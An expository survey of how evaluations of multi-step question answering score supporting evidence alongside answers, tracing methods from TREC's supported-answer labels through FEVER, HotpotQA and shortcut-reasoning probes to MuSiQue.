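# Scoring the evidence as well as the answer: how evaluations of multi-step reasoning check support, and where the checks fail

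## Why a correct answer may have no support, and what a grader can check

To evaluate an AI system, testers give it questions or tasks and score what it produces. Outcome grading scores only the final answer, usually by comparing it with a known correct one. Process grading scores the reasoning steps, or the evidence, that lead to the answer. The difference matters most for multi-step questions, where the system must combine several facts or deductions. Most systems tested today are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Many now work as agents that search the web, open documents and run code before they reply.

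A system can reach a correct answer by sound reasoning from good sources, but also by guessing, recalling the answer from its training text, or making two mistakes that cancel out. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, add that it may have searched through many candidate solutions, and that the score is the same in every case. A correct answer is unsupported when the evidence or reasoning given for it does not establish it.

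The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for the two kinds of grade, where x is the question, y is the final answer, and z₁ to z_T are the steps in between.

Outcome: R(x, y) = 1 if a verifier accepts y as correct, and 0 otherwise.

The process score is R(x, z, y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the score of step t, given the question and the steps so far.

The outcome grade carries one bit of information per question, so it cannot locate the step that went wrong.

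### An invented question and four answers to it

The following example is invented. The question is "In which country did the designer of the Korlund Bridge study engineering?" Two short texts are relevant to it.

- Text 1: "The Korlund Bridge in western Norway opened in 1931. Ilse Tarn designed it."
- Text 2: "The bridge engineer Ilse Tarn studied engineering in Bergen."

The answer is Norway, but neither text gives it alone. Together they form an evidence chain, the ordered passages or steps offered as leading to the final answer. One text links the bridge to Tarn, and the other links Tarn to Bergen.

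Suppose four systems reply. The first answers "Norway" and cites both texts. The second finds neither text and guesses "Norway" because the bridge is there. The third answers "Norway" but cites a real web page about the bridge's tolls that never mentions the designer. The fourth answers "Sweden", citing Text 1 and a tourist leaflet, which it reads correctly but which wrongly places Tarn's studies in Gothenburg.

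| Response | Answer correct? | Sources exist? | Sources entail the answer? | Sources true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Norway", citing both texts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Norway", a guess | Yes | None cited | No | None cited |
| "Norway", citing the toll page | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Sweden", citing Text 1 and the leaflet | No | Yes | Yes | The leaflet is not |

Outcome grading gives the three "Norway" answers full marks and the "Sweden" answer nothing.

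All the failures in the table have real counterparts. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured guessing by asking six leading models questions about a document collection without showing them any of the documents. Random guessing on the yes/no and other two-way questions would have given correct answers to about 3% of all the questions. The models did better than chance on these two-way questions, so they must have known some of the answers from training.

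*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) isolated luck by giving each prompt two possible hidden completions that the model could not tell apart. An answer that was right under one would be wrong under the other. Twenty-one runs ended in a definite answer that the visible information did not support. Eleven were right and ten were wrong, about what coin tosses would give. When a control program then fetched the missing evidence, all ten wrong answers became right, and the eleven right answers stayed the same but now had support. Grading only the outcome would have flagged the ten and passed the eleven, although all twenty-one original answers lacked support.

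*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives a medical example of the irrelevant citation. Asked a biomedical research question, one model replied that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the article number it gave led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. On the leaflet, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the cited document contains false information.

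### What a grader can check

The easiest check is whether the cited source exists, since a program can test whether a link opens. But it catches little, as only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations that Jeong collected failed to lead to a real paper. A language model acting as judge found that 15.9% of the rest pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. (A judge is the person or model that decides whether evidence supports a claim.) A judge from a different family of models found 10.6%, so the measured rate depends considerably on the judge.

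In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop when they checked web citations with three separate tests. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported the specific facts only 39 to 77% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because the checking software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation belonged to only some of them.

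Judging whether a source entails a claim (a single statement) takes more care. *Dr.Credit* (2026) instructs the judge to split the statement into its factual parts and look for each part in the supplied texts, ignoring how well written or authoritative the texts are. In one worked example, the statement is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. One source covers the launch and another covers the money, so only the two together support the statement. *CompareDR* (2026) also allows joint support, but forbids the judge to fill in a missing premise. The judge gives two verdicts, one on the source the system cited and one on all the available evidence. The toll-page answer would fail the first and, provided the judge had Texts 1 and 2, pass the second.

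Even when each citation supports its own sentence, the sentences together may not establish the answer. If Text 2 described a different Ilse Tarn who studied engineering in Bergen, the sources would still support both "Ilse Tarn designed the bridge" and "Ilse Tarn studied in Bergen", but they would not support the conclusion that the bridge's designer studied there. A procedure that scores each sentence against its own citation, like the one Onweller and colleagues used, would miss this error.

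None of these checks tests whether the source is true. That requires outside evidence, so *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives its judge a web search tool. The judge picks out a document's central numerical claims, looks for evidence for or against them, and checks whether the named institution publishes such work. One credible supporting source is enough for a pass. A claim with no corroboration fails, which would catch the leaflet but would also reject a true finding that only one source has reported.

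A system may not have relied on the evidence it cites, even when that evidence supports its answer. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. If the model already has "Berlin" in memory, it may answer first and then attach a document that agrees. Its output, including the citation, is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. A stated reason or citation is faithful if the system actually relied on it. Testers can't establish this by reading the output, so they have to intervene, for instance by altering the evidence. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found no measurable gain in faithfulness among agents trained to give correct answers, which suggests that improving accuracy does not by itself improve faithfulness.

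### What it means for a text to entail a claim

The usual definition of entailment comes from the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, which PASCAL, a European research network, held in 2005. Programs received pairs of short texts and had to decide whether the second followed from the first. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) defined entailment by whether the meaning of one text "can be inferred" from the other, as people would typically interpret them. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) revised the definition so that a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true".

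Logical consequence demands more certainty, because H has to be true in every possible circumstance in which T is true. Some of the contest's pairs meet both standards. For example, if iTunes has seen strong sales in Europe, then there are strong sales for iTunes in Europe. Other pairs meet only the looser standard. A text describing a shootout in May 1993 "that killed" a cardinal counted as entailing that he died in 1993, although he could have died of his wounds a year later. A text calling Yemen an Arab state counted as entailing that its national language is Arabic, although an Arab state could have a different national language.

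The looser standard suits question answering because ordinary texts leave much out. Text 2 mentions Bergen but not Norway, so a strict logical proof would need a further premise that Bergen is in Norway. Dagan and colleagues let annotators assume common knowledge of this kind, but not highly specific facts such as the price one company had paid for another. What counts as common knowledge depends on the reader. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a man from Tauranga. New Zealanders will infer that he is from New Zealand, but most other people have never heard of the town.

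Annotators in the 2005 contest agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, along with a further 13% of the original examples that they considered possibly controversial, so about a third of the material never reached the test. People who later judged parts of the filtered set matched the official labels 91 to 96% of the time. Someone grading real answers cannot discard the disputed cases, and should expect agreement closer to 80%.

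"Most likely true" also has a flaw, which Korman and colleagues illustrate with a raffle. If John entered a raffle with a million tickets, a reader will infer that he most probably lost, but the text leaves open who won. They propose asking whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim itself, not just that it is probable. They also observe that people can reason from a text they know to be false, so the leaflet can entail "Sweden" and still be wrong.

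In multi-step questions, small doubts add up. If each link in a chain has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, a chain of three holds with a probability of 73% and a chain of seven with less than half. Logical consequence doesn't weaken this way, because whatever follows from a consequence of T also follows from T. But the number of steps matters even when none is in doubt. Korman and colleagues describe a proof of a hundred steps, each obvious from the one before. The axioms logically imply the theorem, but a reader shown only the axioms would not be justified in inferring it, so by their definition the axioms do not textually entail it. A grader who approves every link by the everyday standard therefore still has to judge whether the whole chain meets it.

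### Turning verdicts into a score

Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, but only 45 of those correct answers are supported. Outcome grading gives a score of 70, while strict grading, which requires an answer to be both correct and supported, gives 45. The difference is 25 unsupported answers, more than a third of the correct ones.

Published results show gaps of this kind, though what counts as "supported" varies. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) set an especially demanding condition, counting a correct answer only if the agent also responded properly when testers withdrew or reversed the evidence. Under this condition, the score of agents built on Anthropic's Claude models fell from 95% to 41%. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which compares ways of giving agents a memory of past conversations, required support for every checkable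 claim in an answer. Its own system gave correct and fully grounded answers 73.2% of the time, against 55.4% and 58.9% for two rivals, but much of that lead came from making fewer claims. When the judge checked only the core claims that made up the answer, the support rate was 79.3% for the new system and 76.7% and 75.8% for the same rivals, while the highest rate, 82.3%, came from a fourth system.

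Strict grading requires a yes-or-no judgment of the evidence. If the evidence instead has a score between 0 and 1, graders commonly combine it with the answer score in one of three ways. They average the two scores, multiply them, or apply an evidence gate, which gives the answer no credit unless its evidence passes a test, here a score of at least 0.5.

| Case | Answer | Evidence | Gate at 0.5 | Average | Product |
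|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, partial support | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Right, weak support | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, full support from a mistaken source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average lets a high score for the answer or the evidence make up for a low score for the other. A right answer with weak support still earns 0.6, and the "Sweden" answer gets half marks. A gate prevents both results but introduces a sharp cutoff. An answer whose evidence scores 0.49 gets nothing and one at 0.50 gets full marks, so a small error by the judge can decide the whole mark. The product has no cutoff, but any uncertainty in the judge's scoring directly affects the final score.

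*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) scores responses to 150 mathematics problems with a weighted average, giving 0.7 to the steps and 0.3 to the answer. Under that rule, a correct answer with no valid steps would get 3 points out of 10, and a wrong answer could get up to 7. The highest score on answers alone was 5.8, and the highest combined score was 5.14. Markers in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) instead gave zero when a model had forced the right value out of flawed steps. Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, allows a weighted total that has to reach a threshold, a rule that every check must pass, or a mixture of the two.

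### The case for grading only the answer

Outcome grading remains useful despite these problems because it is easy wherever a program can check the answer, and it leaves little room for dispute. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running code against tests settles whether it works, so nobody has to assess the accompanying explanation. Grades for reasoning steps are much less certain. Zheng and colleagues tried several models as judges of these steps, and the best, which they chose to use, reached an agreement of only R = 0.64 with human annotators.

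Outcome grading also gives credit for a valid solution however it was found. Anthropic advises developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find sound approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Process grading can penalize such approaches. The step score of Zheng and colleagues includes a deduction, up to a cap, when the number of steps differs from that of the reference solution, so a correct but roundabout proof loses marks. Better design can reduce this problem. The physics markers gave full credit for valid alternative methods, and *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) compares science solutions with several reference routes instead of one. It also found that solutions ending in a correct answer consistently had higher step scores. Grading only answers may therefore be acceptable for ranking systems over many questions,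 although it cannot establish whether the reasoning in any single reply is sound.

Grading against an answer key sometimes goes wrong. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Still, this kind of mistake is easier to recognize on inspection than a wrong verdict on a disputed step of a proof.

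The case is weaker when the user has to act on one particular answer and cannot check it, and it no longer applies when there is no answer key. Jeong built a test from 12,553 biomedical questions that researchers have not yet resolved. A grader can judge responses to these questions only by their evidence, their reasoning and how openly they acknowledge what remains unknown.

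## 1999 to 2010: the first contests that required a supporting document

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of contests for search systems. In 1999 NIST added a question-answering track, in which systems had to return an answer instead of a ranked list of documents. The answers were short facts, such as the baseball pitcher Nolan Ryan's age when he retired, and systems had to find them in a fixed collection of news articles.

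Each response paired an answer string with the identifier of one document. In 2001 the string was limited to 50 bytes, or about 50 characters, according to NIST's *Common Elements among Tasks*. In 1999, the first year, assessors marked responses only as correct or incorrect. NIST's *Changes from TREC-8 Track* lists the requirement that the document support the answer as new in 2000, and from then on assessors could also mark a response "unsupported". According to NIST's *Question Answering Collections*, this label meant that the string contained a correct response but nobody could tell from the document that it was correct. When TREC later asked for exact answers, assessors also began to use "inexact" for strings with surplus words.

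Lin and Katz (2006) illustrate the labels with the question of which Spanish explorer discovered the Mississippi River.

| Answer string | Content of the document | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Hernando de Soto" | De Soto discovered the Mississippi | Correct |
| "Hernando de Soto" | De Soto died in 1542 while looking for gold along the Mississippi | Unsupported |
| "Hernando de Soto discovered" | Any | Inexact |
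| Another explorer's name | Any | Wrong |

A response could name only one document. The invented question about the Korlund Bridge needs two texts, so no response could have fully supported an answer to it.

Assessors checked whether the document supported the answer, but not whether the document was true. NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, a slide on the 2000 contest, states that they accepted a supported answer even if the document was wrong. Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, notes that the news collection used in later years gave at least two heights for Mount Everest, from different surveys, and that the guidelines allowed all of them. The rule meant that assessors didn't have to fact-check a news archive, but also that a system could get a perfect score with some false answers.

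Until 2001 a system could submit up to five ranked responses to each question. Its score for the question was 1/r, where r was the rank of the first correct response, or 0 if none was correct. The overall score, called the mean reciprocal rank, was the average over all N questions:

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N, with 0 in place of 1/r for a question that the system missed.

From 2000, NIST reported this score in two versions. Strict scoring counted unsupported responses as wrong, and lenient scoring counted them as correct. If a system's first response to a question was unsupported, its second wrong and its third correct, it would get 1/3 under strict scoring and 1 under lenient scoring. Later contests allowed one response per question, so the score became the share of questions answered correctly.

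### Scoring a new system without the assessors

In 2000, a single assessor judged an average of 309 different pairs for each question, or more than 200,000 pairs across the whole contest. Developers couldn't repeat that much human judging every time they changed a system.

NIST therefore released two aids after each contest. One was a set of answer patterns, text templates that match acceptable versions of an answer, such as "Vesuvius" and "Mt. Vesuvius". The other was a list of the documents that assessors had found to support a correct answer, the kind of record evaluators now call gold evidence. NIST did not intend these aids as a test for new systems, but researchers used them as one. They usually published two automatic scores. The strict score required the string to match a pattern and the document to be on the list, while the lenient score ignored the document. Researchers knew that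 the strict score was too low and the lenient score too high, but assumed that together they gave a good idea of a system's true accuracy.

Lin tested that assumption and found that it failed, mainly because the lists were far too short. They averaged 3.95 documents per question for 2002 and 3.90 for 2003, and even a casual look through the collection turned up many more that belonged on them.

The shortage came from the way NIST built the lists. In TREC's older contests for document search, each system contributed its top 100 or so documents for every topic, and assessors judged the combined pool. Earlier research had found that a pool of this depth was fair to systems that had not contributed to it, but that rankings began to suffer when the depth fell below 50. In question answering, each system gave one response, so the depth was one. The entrants also tended to search the same documents.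 In 2001, 10 of the 36 teams used only the documents that NIST's own search engine had ranked for them. Many responses were wrong, so they added nothing to the lists. In 2004, the median score was zero on 92.2% of the short-fact questions.

To measure the damage, a person went through the collection and answered the first 100 questions from 2002 by hand. Apart from differences of opinion, these answers should have scored 1.0, but the automatic strict score was 0.53. Overly narrow answer patterns may have caused some of the loss, since a response had to match a pattern as well as the list.

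Lin also simulated how a system that had not taken part in the contest would score. For each system in the 2002 and 2003 contests, Lin removed from the list the documents that only that system's team had contributed, then scored the system again. Scores fell every time, and the best systems tended to lose the most. The top entry of 2003 dropped from 0.649 to 0.446, which would have moved it from first place to seventh, even though its answers and documents had not changed. An equally good system from outside the contest would have looked much worse than it was.

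If every new system's score had dropped by about the same amount, researchers could still have compared two new systems with each other. Lin tested this by removing the contributions of both systems in each pair. The table shows how often the automatic score then ranked the wrong system higher. It counts only pairs whose official scores differed by more than 0.05, the margin that earlier work on the 2002 contest had found necessary for a reliable comparison.

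| Lin's results | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of strict ranking with official ranking | 0.817 | 0.883 |
| Agreement of lenient ranking with official ranking | 0.820 | 0.807 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, full list | 38 | 13 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, both systems' documents removed | 48 | 49 |
| Largest official difference in a reversed pair, documents removed | 0.254 | 0.262 |

The agreement figures are Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. NIST aimed for 0.9. For 2002, checking documents against the short list ranked systems no better than ignoring the documents did. The last row is more worrying for anyone comparing new methods, because a system that was 25 percentage points better could be ranked lower. The official results are unaffected, because assessors read the documents themselves. Lin considered comparisons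 within a single contest to be sound.

### Right answers beside the wrong documents

Lenient scoring avoids the problem of the short list, but it also credits coincidental matches. In Lin's example, the question is who was the first black heavyweight champion, and the right answer, "Jack Johnson", comes with a document reporting that Louis was the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to be allowed near the crown. The document shows that Johnson came before Louis, but not that Johnson was first. It is near-miss evidence, which is on topic and looks sufficient but lacks something the claim needs. An assessor would mark the response unsupported, while the lenient score would count it as correct.

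The effect was largest for systems that took their answers from the web and then searched the TREC collection for a document to attach. Lin and several colleagues built one such system for the 2002 contest, and it found no supporting document for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers. Lenient scoring could therefore inflate its result by as much as a third, for example from 75 correct answers to 100.

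The other three quarters of the responses could be labeled "correct" even if the system had found the answer somewhere else and added the document later, like the model that already had "Berlin" in memory. TREC's labels showed whether a document supported an answer but could not show whether the system had relied on it.

Strict scoring against an incomplete list therefore denies credit for some valid support, while lenient scoring gives credit for coincidence. Publishing both scores doesn't solve the problem, because the size of each error varies from system to system. The strict score most underrates systems that find good documents no other system found, and the lenient score most overrates those that attach documents carelessly.

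### Attempts to complete the list

To fix this, Lin and Katz found the missing documents by hand for 110 questions, using a collection of about a million news articles. This gave researchers a small test they could reuse.

Lin describes reducing the labour by starting from the known answer. For the question of which volcano destroyed Pompeii, an assessor can search for articles containing both "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius", of which the collection had only 28. Someone still has to read them, because one reports the eruption that buried the city and another is about winemaking in the region.

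The method fails for other questions. A search for "Berlin" and "Germany" returns too many articles to read. Nigeria's population changes over time, and journalists round it differently, so no single search will find every acceptable figure. Some supporting documents don't contain the expected words. One article, dated Thursday, January 20, 1994, mentions that Friday is the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death. A reader can work out from this that he died on January 21, 1924, but a search for "Lenin" and "1924" would miss the article.

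The Lenin case matters most for multi-step questions. Evidence that takes some working out is harder for assessors to find by searching, and harder for other systems to find and add to the pool. It is therefore likely to be missing from the list, and a system that used it would lose marks. Lin thought repeated searching would help, with assessors taking new search terms from the documents they found and continuing until they found few new documents. That should leave fewer documents missing, though assessors could not be sure they had found them all.

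### The Answer Validation Exercise

A program that could judge whether a given document supported the answer would make the list unnecessary. Europe's Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), which ran contests similar to TREC's in several languages, held the Answer Validation Exercise from 2006 to 2008 to encourage such programs.

The organisers treated support as entailment, in the everyday sense used in the 2005 PASCAL contest. The *Overview of the CLEF 2006 Multilingual Question Answering Track* explains that the question and answer were combined into a statement, and the answer counted as probably correct if the accompanying text entailed that statement. In 2006 a person wrote a pattern for each question, such as "Atlantis is …" for "What is Atlantis", and software filled in the competing systems' answers. The *Answer Validation Exercise* page from UNED, the Spanish university that helped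 to develop the task, gives the example "Who was Yasser Arafat?", with the answer "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman". The text is a news report in which President Clinton appeals to "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman Yasser Arafat". A reader would infer from the title that Arafat held the post, although no sentence states it.

Most responses from real systems lacked support. UNED released a Spanish training set of 2,804 text and statement pairs, taken from the contests of 2003 to 2005, and the text entailed the statement in only 676 of them, or 24%. A program that rejected everything would have been right 76% of the time without reading a word. For this reason the organisers measured how well programs found the good answers. Precision P is the share of accepted answers that deserved acceptance, and recall R is the share of deserving answers that the program accepted. The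 F-measure combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Rejecting everything gives a recall of 0, so F is also 0. Accepting everything in the Spanish set gives a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 1, so F is about 0.39. A program's judgments are useful only if its F is higher than that.

Eleven groups took part in 2006 and submitted 38 sets of results in seven languages. Programs whose makers reported using logic came first in the language subtasks they entered. This is some evidence that analysing the meaning of a text helped, but the programs also differed in many other ways, and a program could come first without matching a human assessor.

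By 2008 the task was closer to practical use. Programs received all the answers that competing systems had given to a question and had to label each one as validated or rejected. If they validated any, they also had to select the best. The organisers could then compare these selections with the question-answering systems' own results to see how much adding a validation step might improve those systems. Some of the new measures also gave programs credit for recognizing that every answer was bad.

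Automatic validation removed the need for a complete list of supporting documents, since a program could judge a document that no assessor had seen. But it introduced its own errors and recorded less detail. "Rejected" covered both incorrect answers and answers without enough evidence, which TREC's assessors had recorded separately. Programs were also still scored against human verdicts, so a program that disagreed with a mistaken assessor was marked wrong.

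### Whether every answer needs support

Lin said that support is "not intrinsic to question answering". TREC required it because its questions came with a fixed collection of documents, and Lin thought the idea might suit other settings less well, such as answering from the web or from lists of frequently asked questions. But the web has many unreliable pages, so its users have particular reason to want support.

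Quaero, a research program on the automatic analysis of documents, held evaluations of question answering on web pages in French and English in 2008 and 2009. Quintard, Galibert and colleagues explain in *Question Answering on web data* that systems had to supply a supporting passage with each answer to convince the user. To make the test repeatable, the organisers used a saved collection of about 500,000 pages per language instead of the live web.

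Assessors chose from six labels. "Right" meant a correct answer from a document that justified it, and "full" meant that the system had also quoted a passage proving the answer. "Supported" meant a relevant passage with a wrong answer, which suggests that the system had found useful text but misread it. The other labels were "unsupported", "inexact" and "false". The main scores counted "full" and "right" equally, so quoting the proof did not improve a system's ranking.

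FIDJI, one of the four competing systems, could look for the parts of an answer's justification in several documents and combine them. Quaero's labels could not represent such a justification, because each referred to a single document.

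## 2018 to 2022: datasets with marked evidence, and the shortcuts that satisfied them

TREC's lists of supporting documents were a by-product of judging contest entries. From 2018, researchers built much larger datasets in which people marked the evidence for each item while creating the item, usually sentence by sentence. A program could then score a system's evidence as easily as its answer, even when the evidence was spread over several texts.

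### FEVER: a right verdict and a complete set of sentences

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) contains 185,445 short claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the verdict. A system has to find such sentences itself in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles.

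One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. A sentence in one article places the riots in Los Angeles County, and a sentence in another gives that county as the most populous. Together they form a complete evidence set. Some claims have several such sets, any of which is enough. If E₁ to E_m are the recorded sets, the rule is:

A claim's FEVER score is 1 if the predicted label is correct and the returned sentences include every sentence in at least one marked evidence set, and 0 otherwise. For "not enough info" claims, a correct label is enough.

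A system that labelled the riots claim correctly but returned only the first sentence would score zero. Extra sentences do not lower this score, but they lower a separate precision figure.

The annotators applied a fairly strict standard of support. Evidence that Shakira is a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because she could hold both citizenships, so the guidelines recommended the label "not enough info".

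The first system that Thorne and colleagues built labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.87% with the evidence requirement. Answering "not enough info" every time would score slightly higher, 33.33%, because a third of the test claims have that label and need no evidence. In the contest that followed (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*), 8 of the 23 teams also scored below 33.33%. The winner labelled 68.21% of claims correctly and had a FEVER score of 64.21%. Systems lost some of these marks unfairly because the recorded evidence was incomplete, as TREC's had been.

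The first system also had trouble with near-miss evidence. The team trained two versions, teaching the "not enough info" label with random Wikipedia sentences in one and with sentences from a closely related article in the other. When the team supplied the gold evidence, the version trained on random sentences was more accurate, at 88% against 81%. When the system had to find its own evidence, the random-sentence version scored 23.53%, against 32.57% for the related-article version, because it had never learned to reject near misses.

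Later datasets kept the evidence requirement. *FEVEROUS* (2021) added table cells to the possible evidence, and AVeriTeC applied a similar requirement to real-world claims.

### HotpotQA's joint score

Only 17% of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence of evidence, whereas *HotpotQA* was meant to consist of multi-step questions. To build its 112,779 questions, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed paid online workers two related Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write a question that required both and mark the supporting sentences. In the most common version of the test, a system receives the two original ("gold") paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which resemble the question but are not needed. The system has to give the answer and mark the supporting sentences.

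One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the gold evidence is five sentences from two paragraphs.

The joint score takes four steps:

1. Compare the words of the answer with the gold answer. Precision P_ans is the share of the system's words that are correct, and recall R_ans is the share of the gold words that it gave.
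2. Compare the marked sentences with the gold sentences in the same way, to get P_sup and R_sup.
3. Multiply: P_joint = P_ans × P_sup, and R_joint = R_ans × R_sup.
4. Combine the two products with the F-measure from the Answer Validation Exercise, here called F1.

Suppose a system answers "band Malfunkshun" and marks four sentences, three of them gold.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
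| Answer | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 | 0.67 |
| Evidence | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Joint | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.46 |

The test's overall score is the average over all questions. A question scores zero if the answer has no correct words or the evidence includes no gold sentence. For partly correct responses, the score is more lenient than FEVER's, which would give this response zero because two gold sentences are missing. A stricter version, joint exact match, gives 1 only if the answer and the set of sentences are both exactly right.

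The first system that Yang and colleagues tested had an F1 of 58.28 out of 100 for answers, 66.66 for evidence and 40.86 for the two jointly. Its joint exact match was 11.56. Exact match was a harsh standard even for people. On a sample of questions, they reached a joint F1 of 82.55 but a joint exact match of only 52.30, partly because they often disagreed about which sentences were needed.

### Answering without connecting the facts

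The joint score is meant to reward systems that combine facts, but in 2019 two research groups showed that programs unable to do so could still find many of the answers.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a program that read each of a question's ten paragraphs separately and took its answer from the most promising one. Its answer F1 was 67.08, compared with 69.76 for the best system they listed. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was established to protect. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that the bonobo was once called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can answer from that paragraph alone.

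People could take the same shortcut. On 200 linked questions, they scored an F1 of 87.37 with all the paragraphs and 82.06 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two gold paragraphs. The team also sorted 100 linked questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both steps. In 35, the distractors were too weak to compete with the answer. Another 26 contained redundant details, 8 were single-step questions, and 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers.

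Harder distractors only partly prevented the shortcut. When the team chose paragraphs that fooled the program, its score fell to 46.84, but it recovered to 60.10 after retraining on similar distractors. The shortcut did fail on some questions. For example, the program did little better than chance when asked which of two writers was born first.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) used a program that scored each sentence in isolation. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks where the hotel company linked to the Oberoi family has its head office. The sentence giving Delhi as the head office of "a hotel company" shares so many words with the question that the program can pick it without identifying which company the family owns. Picking a sentence is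 easier than extracting the answer from it, so the 57.2% figure probably overstates how many questions such a program could answer.

They also tested WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset of multi-step questions. A program that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that also read the passages scored between 56.0% and 64.8%.

### Marking the right sentences without combining them

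These experiments showed that shortcuts existed, but not how much ordinary models depended on them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a probe to estimate this dependence for any model. They use the term "disconnected reasoning" for cases where a model handles the supporting facts separately and never uses one to select or interpret another.

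In their example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. One fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The probe works as follows:

1. Remove the first supporting fact from the text and run the model on what remains.
2. Put it back, remove the second fact, and run the model again.
3. Combine the two outputs mechanically. For the answer, keep whichever one the model gave with more confidence. For the evidence, pool the two lists.
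4. Score the result as if it were a single response.

The model never receives both facts at once, so it cannot have connected them in the text. If the pooled response is still right, the question did not require connecting them. For a question with n supporting facts, the probe tries all 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways of splitting them into two groups and keeps the best result. Trivedi and colleagues estimated how much of a model's normal score could come from disconnected reasoning by taking the lower of its normal and probe scores on each question, then averaging across questions.

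They applied this to XLNet, then a recent large language model. Its answer F1 on HotpotQA was 71.9, but only 17.5 points remained after they subtracted what it could score by disconnected reasoning. A much simpler, older network had about as many points left. Most of the apparent progress between the two models may therefore have come from better use of shortcuts.

The probe also cast doubt on the evidence scores. After training on the split texts, XLNet could identify the right paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the right sentences with an F1 of 75.7, still without seeing all the facts together. On the invented Korlund question, a system could get full marks for evidence by marking Text 1 because it is about the bridge and Text 2 because it mentions studying engineering, without noticing that Ilse Tarn links them. HotpotQA's joint score can therefore show that a system found the right sentences,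 but not that it combined them.

The 17.5 points are only an estimate. A model that already knows when the Cold War began can still connect the facts after the probe removes that one, and the probe would wrongly classify its reasoning as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which should be worse for today's models because they know far more.

They also proposed a harder test. Each question appears three times, twice with a supporting fact missing and once with all of them present. The model has to decide each time whether the text is sufficient. Any mistake gives it zero for the question, and otherwise it gets its usual score on the complete version. The harder test reduced the answer score XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

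### MuSiQue: questions whose steps depend on each other

Another response was to change how researchers wrote the questions. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) begins by calculating when a shortcut beats step-by-step reasoning. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes k steps with probability pᵏ. A shortcut that skips to the last step succeeds with probability r, however many steps there are. With p = 0.9 and four steps, reasoning through every step succeeds 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time does better. A good dataset therefore needs r to be lower than pᵏ.

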